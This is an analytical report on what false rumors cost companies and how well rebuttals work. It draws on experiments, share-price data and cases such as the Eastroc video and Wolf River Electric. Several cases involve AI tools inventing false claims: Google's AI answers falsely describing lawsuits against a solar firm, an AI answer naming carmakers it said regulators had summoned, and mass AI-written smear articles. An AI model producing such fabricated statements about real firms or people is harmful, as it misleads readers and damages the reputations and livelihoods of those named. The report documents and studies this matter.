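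The automakers could still have lost far more than Liang and Guo earned, even if the articles put off very few buyers. Suppose an automaker earns 10,000 yuan in profit on each additional car it sells. Eight lost sales, or one for every 10 million of the articles' 80 million views, would then cost automakers as much as Liang and Guo made from the whole campaign. One lost sale per million views would cost them 800,000 yuan, ten times as much. The profit per car and the rates of lost sales are invented, and the true loss could be zero.

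Measuring the real figure would be difficult. An event study needs a specific day on which the rumor reached investors, but these campaigns spread thousands of articles over months. Comparing one automaker's sales with another's would also work poorly, because the Shanghai campaign attacked several automakers at once.

For a firm with few customers, a single lost sale can exceed the $11,000 that the Shanghai pair earned in total. Wolf River lost a $150,000 contract over Google's false text, about 13 times that amount.

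### Why more stories need not mean more harm

People can read only so much in a day, so if a thousand new rumors compete for the same readers, most will get very little attention, and the damage will grow much more slowly than the number of rumors. The Shanghai figures support this objection. The average posting got about 114 views, and some may have come from automated programs or from people who had already seen a similar article. A car buyer who reads for the tenth time that Xiaomi's sales are falling learns nothing new, although repetition can make a claim seem better established.

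The harm also depends on what people would have seen instead of the false articles. An AI-generated rumor about NIO leaves the company no worse off if it takes the place of a human-written one, but it adds to the harm if the reader would otherwise have watched a cooking video. The platforms' view counts don't distinguish between these cases.

However, an average of 114 views is consistent with a few postings spreading widely. If 1 percent of the postings had received 90 percent of the views, those 7,000 postings would have averaged over 10,000 views each, and the rest fewer than 12. Posting 700,000 times also gives someone many more chances to have a story spread. Suppose each posting had a 1 in 100,000 chance of spreading widely. A person who wrote ten articles a day for a year would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one doing so, while the Shanghai pair could expect seven. Their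 advantage would be smaller in practice, because many of the postings were variations on the same story and would have tended to spread or fail together.

AI-made content can also attract a very large audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels using synthetic newsreaders, invented headlines and AI-written scripts to cover the war in Ukraine. One video claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. But far more people follow a war than an automaker's quarterly sales, and without these channels some of the viewers might have watched false videos made by people instead.

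A false rumor that few people see does less harm to a large company than to a small one. A hundred views make no difference to Xiaomi, which millions of people already have an opinion about. For a local solar contractor, a hundred views could include most of the people considering hiring it that month, and the false article might be one of the few results when they search for its name. AI systems that search the web may also pick up articles that hardly anyone has read.

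The objection is reason enough to reject any estimate that multiplies the number of AI-made stories by the damage from a famous hoax. But it assumes that the extra stories mostly compete with one another, which these figures neither confirm nor rule out.

### Whether investors already price the risk

Another approach is to check whether share prices reflect investors' worries about AI-made misinformation in general. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that exposure to news about AI and misinformation affects US share returns. The study measures the effect of exposure to this news, so it isn't evidence that AI-made rumors are costing companies money.

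Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Software sorted their vocabulary into topics and matched the relevant ones to categories of AI risk, including misinformation. For each category, Shen calculated how far each day's coverage was above or below the level expected from recent days. Shen then estimated each share's beta, here meaning how strongly its price moved with these surprises in coverage.

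Shen then compared the top fifth of shares by misinformation beta with the bottom fifth. After Shen adjusted for other known influences on returns, the top fifth earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points more per month, or roughly 6 to 7 points a year. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43 points a month and not statistically significant. The other three risk categories Shen tested had no reliable effect.

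The misinformation measure was based on a single topic, mostly about elections, government policy, regulation and online platforms. Its peaks came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act and a White House executive order. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that AI policy had become clearer. High-beta shares did relatively well at such times, and their owners earned extra returns for the risk that policy would become less clear.

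A false rumor about one company would barely affect this measure. In Shen's framework, investors should not earn a higher return for bearing the risk of harm to a single firm, because they can spread that risk across many shares. The extra return is also a gain to the owners of high-beta shares, so it is not an estimate of what rumors cost. Shen found the same effect in the years before ChatGPT came out, when it was not yet practical to make money by producing 700,000 articles on five computers.

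## What is known about lost sales

Firms usually keep daily and regional sales figures secret from rivals. Few people outside Eastroc, for example, know how many bottles shops sold on June 26, 2026, although the company's share price that day is public. Listed companies publish sales totals a few times a year, and private ones may publish nothing. Wolf River is a private company with 200 employees, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* (2025).

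Lost sales also take longer to appear than a fall in a share price. A homeowner, for example, may take months to choose a solar installer.

Experiments avoid the need for confidential sales data by asking people what they would buy. They can also distinguish whether people avoid a firm because they think badly of it or because they expect that other people do.

### What people think other people believe

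*Fooling Them, Not Me?* (Mariconda, Pizzetti and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 799 people from a British survey panel. It distinguishes a person's own opinion of a firm from a second-order judgment, which is what the person believes others think of it. Earlier research had found that people tend to assume the media influence others more than themselves. The researchers therefore expected false stories to damage second-order judgments more than people's own opinions.

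In the first experiment, 300 people read about an invented airline with a good, bad or neutral reputation. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted and admired it, and how much they thought most other people did. After some arithmetic to distract them, they read a false story about a misdeed by the airline and rated the airline again. Some saw a warning that fact-checkers had found the story false.

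The second experiment had 400 participants and used an invented computer maker. In the false story, one of the company's laptop batteries had exploded, either because inspectors had missed a fault or because the company had ignored the danger to save money. The table shows the average change in ratings after people read the stories.

| | Own opinion | Belief about others' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, all participants | −1.03 | −1.19 |
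| Airline, good reputation | −1.04 | −1.40 |
| Airline, bad reputation | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Airline, with warning | −0.71 | −0.98 |
| Computer maker, all participants | −1.05 | −1.29 |
| Computer maker, good reputation | −1.87 | −2.33 |
| Computer maker, bad reputation | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Computer maker, with warning | −0.83 | −1.14 |

People expected others to be more affected than themselves, especially when the firm had a good reputation. But this gap was small compared with the fall in their own opinions of the firm. Even people who saw the warning thought less of the firm afterwards. The experiments did not measure whether they believed the story, so some may have doubted the warning.

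The firms with bad reputations lost very little. Mariconda and colleagues suggest that the stories only confirmed what people already thought of them. The scale may also be responsible, because participants had scored these firms' reputations at 1.54 and 1.75 out of 7, which left little room for a fall.

The second experiment also asked how willing people were to buy from the computer maker. Among people with the same second-order judgment, those whose own opinion was one point lower were 0.76 points less willing to buy. Among people with the same opinion of their own, a second-order judgment one point lower went with a drop of 0.27 points. For the computer maker with a good reputation, these figures imply a fall in willingness to buy of about two points:

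1.87 × 0.76 + 2.33 × 0.27 ≈ 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0

Beliefs about others would account for about 30% of that fall if the opinions caused the change in willingness to buy, which the experiment could not establish. The description of the firm could have influenced all three answers.

The third experiment tried to test the cause directly. Ninety-nine people read about a well-regarded restaurant chain and then read a false story, marked with a fact-checkers' warning, that its food had contained rat poison. After the participants rated the chain, the researchers told some of them that the other members of an online chat, whom the researchers had invented, had given it the same rating. They told the rest that these members had rated it lower.

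People who heard that others thought less of the chain lowered their own rating from 4.16 to 3.83, while the rest did not change theirs. The researchers estimated that this shift reduced willingness to visit the restaurants by 0.18 points (95 percent range 0.003 to 0.63). But the two groups did not differ significantly in willingness to visit or invest, or in whether they chose to defend the chain in the chat.

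Adding up the effects in the researchers' model suggests that people who heard about the lower ratings were about 0.4 points *more* willing to visit. This is probably due to chance, since their average opinion of the chain was already 4.16 before they heard what others thought, compared with roughly 3.4 in the other group. The experiment is decent evidence that people adjust their opinions toward what they think others believe, but weak evidence that restaurants lose customers as a result.

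Judgments about what other people believe probably matter more to investors and bank depositors than to most shoppers. A depositor who knows that a rumor is false may still lose money if everyone else withdraws theirs, whereas a diner loses nothing when others avoid a restaurant. Shoppers may care more about other people's beliefs when they buy something to share. Someone who knows that the Eastroc video was fake might still hesitate to serve the drink to guests who may believe it. A homeowner may also worry that a solar company will lose so many customers that it cannot honor its warranty. The three experiments tested none of these situations.

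### From intentions to purchases

The participants spent no money and had never bought anything from the invented firms. A regular customer of a real restaurant knows the food and perhaps the staff, and may more easily dismiss a story about rat poison. But a real rumor can reach a customer many times, sometimes through friends, while the participants read each story once.

Mariconda and colleagues acknowledge that intentions may predict behavior poorly and recommend measuring what people actually do. They cite Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 review of 47 experiments, in which changing people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behavior by only 0.36, or a little over half as much. Many of the experiments were about health habits, so the ratio may differ for shopping.

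Converting a two-point fall on a seven-point scale into a percentage of lost sales would therefore be a mistake. The experiments also provide little evidence about AI in particular. According to the Institute for Public Relations, they ran from August 2022 to August 2023 and used short posts in the style of ordinary fake news, not realistic AI-generated video.

### What real sales figures show

Sales fell very sharply after some rumors from before AI. In 1991, leaflets in New York claimed that the Ku Klux Klan made Tropical Fantasy, a cheap soft drink popular in Black neighborhoods, and that the drink made Black men sterile. Brooklyn Bottling, the small company that made the drink, said its sales fell by about 70 percent. This is the company's own figure, without a comparison group, but a drop that large is hard to explain by the weather or a rival's discount. Customers could also easily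 switch to another soft drink.

A rumor about Procter & Gamble spread much further, but its effect on sales is harder to see. From around 1980, people claimed that the company's moon-and-stars trademark was a satanic symbol, and in 1985 the company began removing it from packages. Procter & Gamble sold dozens of brands, each with its own promotions and competitors. If the rumor had reduced sales of a few brands by 2 percent, the company's total sales would hardly have changed.

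Even detailed sales data may not show how much a rumor reduced sales. In 2003, some Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. The reason for the boycott was true, but measuring its effect raises the same problems as measuring a rumor's. The economists Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie used weekly supermarket data and estimated that the boycott cut sales by 26 percent at its peak and 13 percent over six months. But French wine sales usually rise for the winter holidays and then fall, and the boycott began just as they would have dropped anyway. Once Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz allowed for this pattern, they found no effect.

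Restaurant reviews allow a better comparison because the review site Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, although customers like them about equally. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School compared the revenues of Seattle restaurants just above and below these cut-offs. An extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 percent for independent restaurants but not for chains, which diners already knew.

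Luca studied ordinary reviews, not fake ones, but his result supports the view that false claims hurt small firms most. The losses that the plumbing company and the plastic surgeon blamed on fake reviews look high by comparison, because at 9 percent per star, a business would have to lose almost three stars to lose 25 percent of its revenue. Still, people may choose a surgeon more carefully than a restaurant, and a single shocking review could do more harm than its effect on the average rating suggests.

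### Wolf River's losses, item by item

Wolf River's case is unusual because several customers told the company why they were leaving. Wolf River Electric's complaint lists these losses:

| Date in 2025 | What the company lost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Contract for a home solar system | $39,680 |
| March 4 | Proposal that a potential customer refused | $26,400 |
| March 5 | Contract for a larger solar system | $150,000 |
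| March 11 | Non-profit's solar project | $147,400 |
| March 11 | The same non-profit's lighting project | $26,644 |

The total is $390,124, close to the $388,000 in terminated contracts that The Star reports. But it includes $26,400 for the March 4 customer, who had only received a proposal. Without that, the canceled projects add up to $363,724. These figures are prices, so the lost profit would be smaller.

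The evidence that Google's text caused these losses is fairly strong. The March 3 customer mentioned lawsuits that came up in a Google search, and the March 5 customer repeated specific claims from the false text. The non-profit's explanation is less clear, because it cited "several lawsuits in the last year" involving the attorney general's office without mentioning Google. The non-profit could have read the false text, heard the claim from a competitor, or confused Wolf River with one of the solar lenders that the attorney general sued in March 2024.

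Those real lawsuits could also have made homeowners more wary of solar companies in general. Google's text also cited real customer reviews of Wolf River, and a critical review can drive a customer away on its own. These other causes matter little for a customer who quoted the false text, but they make an estimate much less reliable if it includes people who never contacted the company.

Wolf River's larger claims depend on such people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter that Google received in March 2025, in which Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In June the company estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

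All the losses in the table date from 2025, so none of them is part of the $24.7 million. The Star reports that sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancellations in late 2024, but the complaint doesn't give amounts for them. One way to check the claim is to ask what Wolf River would have lost in 2024 if every nine days had been as bad as March 3 to 11, 2025:

| Period in 2024 | Days | Lost sales at the March 2025 rate |
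|---|---|---|
| From September 2, when staff found the false text | 121 | $5.2 million |
| From May 1, the month Google launched AI Overviews | 245 | $10.6 million |

Even the second figure is less than half of $24.7 million. For the full amount to be right, Wolf River must have lost more from people who never called than from the customers it knew about. That is possible, because most people who read that a contractor is facing a lawsuit will call a different contractor. But those nine days may have been unusually bad, and the false text may not have been online since May.

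It is also unclear what the $24.7 million measures. The letter calls it damages, while The Star describes a loss of nearly $25 million in sales. If the figure is lost sales, and Wolf River would have kept a hypothetical 20 percent of them after paying for panels and labor, the lost profit would be about $4.9 million.

The list of contracts does not cover all of the harm. Wolf River may have lost potential staff, since a job applicant on Reddit called the supposed lawsuit a red flag. Google's text also encouraged people to complain to the attorney general, and the company says several customers did. Those complaints could remain on file after Google corrects its text.

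As of January 2026, no court had decided whether the company had really lost the $24.7 million. That month a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The amount mattered to that decision only because Google could tell from it that the claim exceeded the $75,000 minimum for federal cases of this kind.

A firm or person with a few large customers has the best chance of tracing a loss, since a company with millions of customers, such as a drinks maker, cannot ask them all why they bought something else. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* describes a lawsuit by Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, who alleges that organizers canceled a concert after an AI summary falsely called him a convicted sex offender.

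### Li Auto and the Mega

The Chinese automaker Li Auto launched its first fully electric car, the Mega, on March 1, 2024. People online said the tall, rounded vehicle looked like a coffin, and some shared photos edited to make it look like a hearse. The company's founder, Li Xiang, complained of organized, illegal attacks, and some people blame the car's weak sales on the online smears.

The smears may have put some buyers off, but the car had other problems. It cost 559,800 yuan, or about $78,000, while a rival electric people carrier, Xpeng's X9, had gone on sale two months earlier from 359,800 yuan. The car's unusual shape could also have put off people who had seen only official photos, not fake ones. Calling it a coffin is an opinion rather than a false claim.

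Li Auto gave investors a different explanation. On March 21 it cut its forecast for first-quarter deliveries from at least 100,000 cars to between 76,000 and 78,000. Li said that the company had planned for the Mega as if the car already had an established market, and had focused too much on sales volume. The forecast covered all of Li Auto's models, and Mega deliveries had begun only that month, so much of the shortfall was probably in models that were not the subject of the hearse comparisons.

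The Mega is therefore a poor example of sales lost to false rumors. It is an even poorer example of harm from AI, since anyone can add a funeral symbol to a photo with ordinary editing software. Daily orders and cancellations might show whether sales dropped when the edited pictures spread, but the effect of the pictures would still have to be separated from buyers' reactions to the price and the genuine design, which they learned about in the same few days.

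### Eastroc's sales after the video

The video appeared too late in the second quarter of 2026 to explain much of that quarter's slowdown in Eastroc's energy drink revenue. If it had cut sales by 10 percent on each of the nine days that remained, revenue for the quarter would have been about 1 percent lower:

10% × 9 ÷ 91 ≈ 1%

Eastroc sells through distributors, so a fall in shop sales may take time to affect the company's own sales. If shoppers avoided the drink in late June, shops would first have had unsold bottles, and distributors might have reduced their orders only weeks later. A lasting effect should be easier to see in later quarters, but by then Eastroc also faced new competition.

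The video spread nationwide, so there is no obvious region to use for comparison. Eastroc's published results are consistent with a small loss of customers or none.

### The data that would settle it

Researchers could use a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether sales of a product like Eastroc's fell more in places where more people had watched the video. They would need daily sales by shop or region for several months before and after the video, and the number of people in each region who saw it. The company may already have some of the sales data, because customers scan codes inside its bottle caps to claim prizes. The video platforms have data on where their viewers were.

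Researchers would need data from many shops to detect a small drop in sales. If a typical shop's weekly sales vary by 20 percent for ordinary reasons, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2 percent drop would require about 1,600 shops where many people had seen the video and 1,600 where few had. Researchers would need more shops if heat waves or local promotions affected many of them at once. Data on prices, promotions and sales of competing drinks would help rule out other explanations.

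Changes in the wording of Google's answers could provide the comparison for Wolf River. The complaint shows that different searches produced different false stories, including a lawsuit in 2022 and another in March 2024. If people who typed the same words on the same day got different answers partly by chance, researchers could compare those who saw a false answer with those who did not, counting how many in each group later asked for a quote or signed a contract.

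The search words would have to be the same because someone who searches for "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" may already be suspicious of the company, whatever Google answers. Google would have to supply the search records, and Wolf River would have to supply its list of inquiries and contracts, with customers' identities protected. Wolf River's lawyers could request the search records as evidence, if Google still has them.

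## Whether rebuttals undo the damage

A firm that answers a false rumor has to mention it, which exposes some people to the rumor for the first time. Advisers therefore disagree about whether firms should answer. INSEAD Knowledge, a website run by the business school INSEAD, advises companies to consider staying silent if a claim is ludicrous enough to fade by itself. Its example is McDonald's, which eventually stopped responding to online stories that its burgers contained worms. The stories faded, but rumors also fade when firms answer them, so the example doesn't show that silence helped.

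Many managers worry that a denial will make things worse. *Familiarity backfire effects?* (Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 301 managers, 69 percent of whom had heard that correcting misinformation might backfire. Their average concern was 67 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who encountered misinformation more often in daily life were more worried.

People tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Someone who reads a firm's rebuttal and later remembers the rumor but forgets the correction might therefore believe the rumor more than if the firm had said nothing. In an influential 2005 study, people increasingly misremembered health claims marked "false" as true. But the study had no comparison group that saw the claims without the mark, so it could not show that the correction had made matters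 worse.

### Whether a correction strengthens belief

Nibat and colleagues ran five experiments with 4,337 people in total to compare the effects of repeating a false story and correcting it. Most of the stories were hoaxes that had actually circulated about well-known brands, such as the claim that workers at the Corona brewery urinate into the beer.

In the first experiment, 466 people read 12 negative stories about companies, half of them false, and then did an unrelated task. Afterward they read the same stories mixed with 12 new ones. Some participants saw the false stories labeled "False based on 3rd party fact-checkers," others saw "Disputed by 3rd party fact-checkers," and the rest saw no label. Everyone rated each story's accuracy from 1 to 4 and their feelings about the brand from 1 to 7.

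The later experiments changed one feature at a time. The second added invented brands. In the third, people saw the label the second time they read a story, then gave their ratings when they read it again without the label. In the fourth, people saw the label only the first time they read a story, as would someone who learns of a rumor from its correction.

| Experiment | Repetition: change in belief | "Disputed" label: change in belief | "False" label: change in belief | "False" label: change in brand rating |
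|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: known brands | +0.15 | −0.18 | −0.59 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| 2: known brands | +0.30 | −0.21 | −0.42 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| 2: unknown brands | +0.23 | −0.14 | −0.44 | +0.27 |
| 3: label gone by the time of rating | +0.18 | Not tested | −0.48 | +0.19 |
| 4: label on first reading only | +0.21 | −0.26 | −0.54 | +0.22 |

Repetition raised belief by 0.28 to 0.45 standard deviations, while the "false" label lowered it by 0.64 to 1.10. People who read a story twice, once with a "false" label, believed it less than people who read it once without a label. The fifth experiment repeated the fourth with 994 people and a three-day wait before the ratings, and again found no backfire.

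The "disputed" label had a weaker effect, lowering belief by 0.21 to 0.46 standard deviations. In the first four experiments, this only canceled out the effect of repetition. In the second experiment, belief was 0.09 points higher after two readings and a "disputed" label than after one reading without a label, for both known and unknown brands. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a firm has little reason to use the vaguer word when "false" works better.

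These experiments tested labels from independent fact-checkers, and a firm's own denial might persuade fewer people. They also did not test realistic AI-generated video. Still, they are good evidence that a clear correction does not usually make people believe a rumor more.

### Why disbelief is not enough

People can stop believing a rumor and still like the brand less. The second experiment by Nibat and colleagues included 169 people who rated the brands without reading any stories, which gives an idea of what the stories cost:

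| Average brand rating, 1 to 7 | Known brands | Unknown brands |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 5.45 | 4.63 |
| False story read twice, no label | 3.87 | 3.33 |
| Read twice, "disputed" the second time | 3.88 | 3.30 |
| Read twice, "false" the second time | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Read once, with a "false" label | 3.76 | 3.43 |

The "false" label reversed about a fifth of the loss for unknown brands and almost none of it for known ones. The true loss is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the people who read stories had seen two dozen unflattering ones about various companies and rated each brand directly after an unpleasant headline about it. If so, the label reversed a larger share of the loss.

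An older experiment suggests why liking is slow to recover. In 1981 the marketing researchers Alice Tybout, Bobby Calder and Brian Sternthal studied a rumor that McDonald's used worm meat. Nibat and colleagues recount that sales fell although customers said they did not believe the rumor, and that people who did not believe it still rated eating at McDonald's less favorably. In the experiment, directly refuting the rumor did little to help, perhaps because it made people think of McDonald's and worms together again.

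Two indirect responses worked better. One linked worms to something pleasant, a sauce at a good French restaurant. The other asked people about the McDonald's they usually went to, which reminded them of their own visits. McDonald's could not realistically have used the first response in its advertising, but a firm can easily remind customers of what they already like about it. Eastroc might have won back more customers with an ordinary advertisement than with another statement about the founder's video, although nobody has tested this.

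The brand ratings also suggest that the fear of spreading a rumor is partly justified, even though corrections do not strengthen belief. For an unknown brand, the "false" label raised the rating by 0.27 points among people who had already read the story. People who first met the story with the label attached rated the brand 1.20 points lower than people who had read nothing. On these figures, a correction would have to reach more than four people who knew the rumor for each person who would otherwise never have heard it:

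1.20 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 4.4

The required number would be lower if the table exaggerates the loss. It would also be lower if many of the new people were going to hear the rumor anyway, because a correction protects them. In the fourth experiment, people rated the accuracy of unlabeled stories at 2.10 when seeing them for the first time, and at 1.77 when they had first seen them with a "false" label. A firm should therefore answer publicly when a rumor is spreading fast, but when few people have heard it, the firm should reply only to those who ask.

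### Warning people in advance

Some firms can expect to be attacked. Xiaomi, for instance, has already been the target of several campaigns. Boman (2021), in *Examining characteristics of prebunking strategies to overcome PR disinformation attacks*, tested whether it helps to warn people beforehand, which researchers call prebunking.

The 965 participants watched a 30-second video accusing the Humane Society of the United States, an animal charity, of misusing donations. Some read a message from the charity before the video, some read it afterward, and 121 saw only the video. The table shows how far opinions of the charity fell on a 100-point scale among people who got a warning or no message.

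| Message before the video | Average fall in opinion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2 points |
| Basic warning and rebuttal | 10.4 points |
| The same, with details about the attackers | 7.9 points |
| The same, telling readers that what to believe is up to them | 4.9 points |
| Both additions | 1.3 points |

People who got a warning also said they were less likely to share or react positively to the video. Their ratings averaged 2.5 to 2.7 on a seven-point scale, depending on the message, compared with 3.8 for those who got none. This is some evidence against the idea that silence keeps a rumor from spreading, though what people say they would share only roughly predicts what they do share.

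The timing of the charity's message made little difference, and seems to have mattered much less than whether the charity responded at all. People who read the message before the video rated the charity's reputation at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for those who read it afterward. Overall opinions of the charity fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Some of the benefit may have come from another part of the charity's message, which said that it had spent $139.1 million on animal protection in one year. That might have impressed even people who had never seen the video, and the group that got no message missed it along with the rebuttal. The experiment also took only about 20 minutes, whereas a real warning might come weeks before the rumor. Donors may forgive a charity they admire more readily than shoppers forgive a drinks company.

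Another experiment found that correcting a story afterward works better than warning people first. Olenberger, Schoch and Utz, in *The information processing of fake news* (2026), showed people invented news stories styled as Facebook posts. One group saw a warning and headlines about the true events before each false story, a second group saw them directly below the story, and a third saw neither. In the main comparison, 287 people rated how believable the stories were on a seven-point scale.

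| Average believability | While reading | About 5 minutes later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Correction before the story | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Correction after the story | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Olenberger and colleagues think that people who have just read a false story notice that it conflicts with the true one and think harder about which to believe. That would explain why correcting afterward worked better, but the experiment did not measure how hard people thought.

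The benefit faded quickly in both groups. The correction after the story lowered believability by 2.3 points at first but by only 1.0 point two weeks later. A firm's single statement may therefore lose more than half its effect within two weeks. Nibat and colleagues found a similar loss for brands. After three days, the "false" label still reduced belief, but it no longer made people like the brands significantly more than if they had read the story once without a label.

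The charity and news-post experiments did not use false stories about firms, so they are only an indirect guide to how a company should respond. In both, some response was better than none. Firms usually learn of a rumor after it has started to spread, and these results don't suggest that responding then is too late.

### Letting other people answer

*How to Counter Fake News* (Etter, Haack and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2025) argues that ignoring rumors, demanding their removal and issuing factual corrections are all inadequate. It advises companies to monitor how a story spreads and who spreads it, to be open with customers and other partners before any crisis, and to get credible allies to speak up for them. The aim is to show people that others reject the rumor too.

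The advice about allies has the clearest link to evidence. The same four researchers ran the experiments on second-order judgments, in which people lowered their own rating of a restaurant chain after hearing that others had rated it lower. But no participants heard allies defend the chain. Such a defense could plausibly raise ratings again, though people may discount praise from allies the company has recruited.

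There is less evidence for the rest of the advice. The advice to be open beforehand is consistent with Liu and Moss's finding that investors react less to fake articles about companies with clearer accounts, but clear accounts may not change how customers react. Monitoring is common sense, since a firm can't answer a rumor it hasn't noticed, but the three experiments did not test whether firms that monitor rumors lose less.

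Nibat and colleagues disagree with the four researchers less than it first appears. Factual corrections usually reduce belief in a rumor, and fail mainly at restoring people's liking for the brand. A firm could use a fact-checker's verdict to reduce belief and its loyal customers to help restore liking.

### What investors need to hear

Investors care more about whether the story is true and what others will do than about whether they like the firm. A rebuttal's value to them depends on how likely the firm would be to issue it even if the story were true.

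Take the earlier example of a story that would cut a firm's value by 40 percent and that investors give a one-in-ten chance of being true. The share price falls by 4 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much each answer should help:

Probability after the answer = (0.1 × a) ÷ (0.1 × a + 0.9 × b)

Here a is the chance that this answer would appear if the story were true, and b is the chance if the story were false. The values of a and b in the table are invented.

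| Answer | a | b | Probability that the story is true | Remaining fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A denial that almost any firm would issue | 95% | 99% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| A denial that regulators would punish if it were untrue | 30% | 99% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Convincing proof from an outsider | 2% | 80% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A routine denial hardly helps, because a guilty firm would issue one too. But silence is dangerous, because guilty firms are more likely than innocent ones to stay silent. If 99 percent of innocent firms and 95 percent of guilty ones would deny the story, a firm's silence raises the probability of guilt to 36 percent, and its share price should fall by 14 percent. A firm known for never commenting on rumors would avoid most of this drop, since investors would learn little from its silence.

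The known cases fit this reasoning, but they are too few to test it. Eastroc's shares fell at the first opening after the company denied the rumor, then hit their upper limit after a police notice. iFlytek's shares were still down 4.2 percent two days after the company rejected the article about it. Other news may have moved the price in both cases.

Stock exchange filings would allow a better test. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges require listed companies to publish a clarification when a rumor could significantly affect their share price. Researchers can measure how much of the fall the company's shares then recover:

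Share recovered = (later price − lowest price) ÷ (price before the rumor − lowest price)

Eastroc's shares had recovered 114 percent of their fall by the close on the Monday after the denial, based on closing prices. United Airlines' shares had recovered about 85 percent of theirs by the close on the day of the false story. These figures include any recovery that would have happened without a rebuttal, so a high percentage doesn't prove that the rebuttal worked. The United figure is also measured from a low that lasted only minutes.

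Researchers would have to compare many clarifications to find out whether speed, detail or outside proof makes them more effective. One difficulty is that firms choose how to respond. A company with a recording that disproves the rumor will publish it, while a company that offers only a denial may be hiding something. Proof would then appear to work better partly because the firms that had it were innocent. Researchers could reduce this problem by excluding rumors that later turned out to be true, or by comparing companies that faced similar claims.

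### Eight carmakers in one day

Eight carmakers answered a rumor very quickly in May 2026. The state broadcaster CCTV had reported on complaints about "battery locking," in which a carmaker uses a remote software update to limit how much of a battery the owner can use. It also said that regulators had summoned eight carmakers and put three under investigation, but did not name them. According to Gasgoo, a Chinese car industry website, a list of eight names then spread rapidly on social media, reportedly from an AI system's answer to someone's question.

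All eight companies denied the story in separate statements on Saturday, May 9. Caijing's *比亚迪、特斯拉、小鹏、理想等车企否认被约谈* (2026) shows that BYD, Tesla, Xpeng, Li Auto and GAC Aion had issued denials by 2 p.m. Zhang and Xiao's *BYD, Tesla, and Six Other Carmakers Deny Report Chinese Authorities Called Them* (2026) shows that Nio, Aito and Zeekr followed that day. Mainland investors therefore had the denials before trading resumed on Monday. Eastroc also issued its denial on a Saturday, but only after its shares had fallen for four days.

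Others soon supported the companies' denials. CCTV corrected its report to say that regulators had summoned eight carmakers since 2020 over several issues, including sudden acceleration, battery fires and software updates. Liu Yan of the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers said the association had checked with regulators and found no summonses or investigations over the matter. This was stronger evidence than the denials alone, although the association represents the industry and so is not fully independent.

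The denials were also specific enough to check. Xpeng said it had not recently received any such summons and was not under investigation. If a carmaker had denied ever being summoned about anything, CCTV's corrected report would have contradicted it if it turned out to be one of the eight.

However, the companies could deny the summonses but not the complaints about batteries, which were real. Zhang and Xiao report that the complaints website Chezhiwang listed 45,691 cases of battery locking. According to Gasgoo's *Who "Stole" Your EV's Range?*, owners said their cars' range had dropped from 500 kilometers to barely 300 after an update, and the furor drew public attention to battery locking. Someone who read that Tesla had not been summoned might have learned about the practice for the first time. Any sales the carmakers lost that month could therefore be due to the false list, the true complaints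 or the denials.

### Matching the answer to the audience

The evidence suggests that investors and bank depositors need different rebuttals. Investors need proof that would be hard for a firm to produce if the rumor were true, ideally from an outsider and before the market opens. Depositors need such proof too, but they also need to know that other depositors have heard it, because even people who disbelieve a rumor may join a run if they expect others to. A public statement that depositors know others have read would therefore help a bank more than a private letter to each of them.

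Customers who have heard the rumor need a plain statement that it is false, preferably with an account of what really happened, and some reminder of why they liked the firm. It may be best for the firm to say nothing to people who have not heard the rumor and probably won't.

Small firms may benefit most from a correction but have the hardest time getting one. In Nibat and colleagues' second experiment, the "false" label improved ratings for unknown brands but not for known ones. But fact-checkers have little time for claims about a local solar contractor like Wolf River. The company could explain the error to customers who told it why they were leaving, but it couldn't reach homeowners who read Google's answer and never called.

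### What a field test would need

None of these experiments measured purchases, though Nibat and colleagues recommend that future research do so. A company could measure them by randomly dividing users of a video platform or its own app into four groups while a rumor is spreading. One group would see a denial, another outside proof, a third an ordinary advertisement from the company that did not mention the rumor, and the fourth nothing. The advertisement is necessary because any message from a company may raise sales.

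The platform would also need to record who had already watched the false video. Researchers could then measure separately whether a rebuttal wins back people who knew the rumor and whether it drives away people who did not. Advocates of silence worry about the second effect, which an average over both groups could hide.

The test would have to be large. If 10 percent of people normally buy the product in a given week and a rebuttal raises this to 10.2 percent, researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Since the effect of corrections fades, they would also have to follow purchases for several weeks. A company would have to prepare the messages and the random groups in advance, because it will not want to design an experiment during a crisis.

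A test on investors could be much smaller if it used prices from the hour after each clarification. If prices typically vary by 2 percent in that hour for other reasons, about 63 denials without proof and 63 clarifications with outside proof would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Researchers would need the exact minute of each announcement and would have to exclude any made while the exchange was closed, as Eastroc's was.

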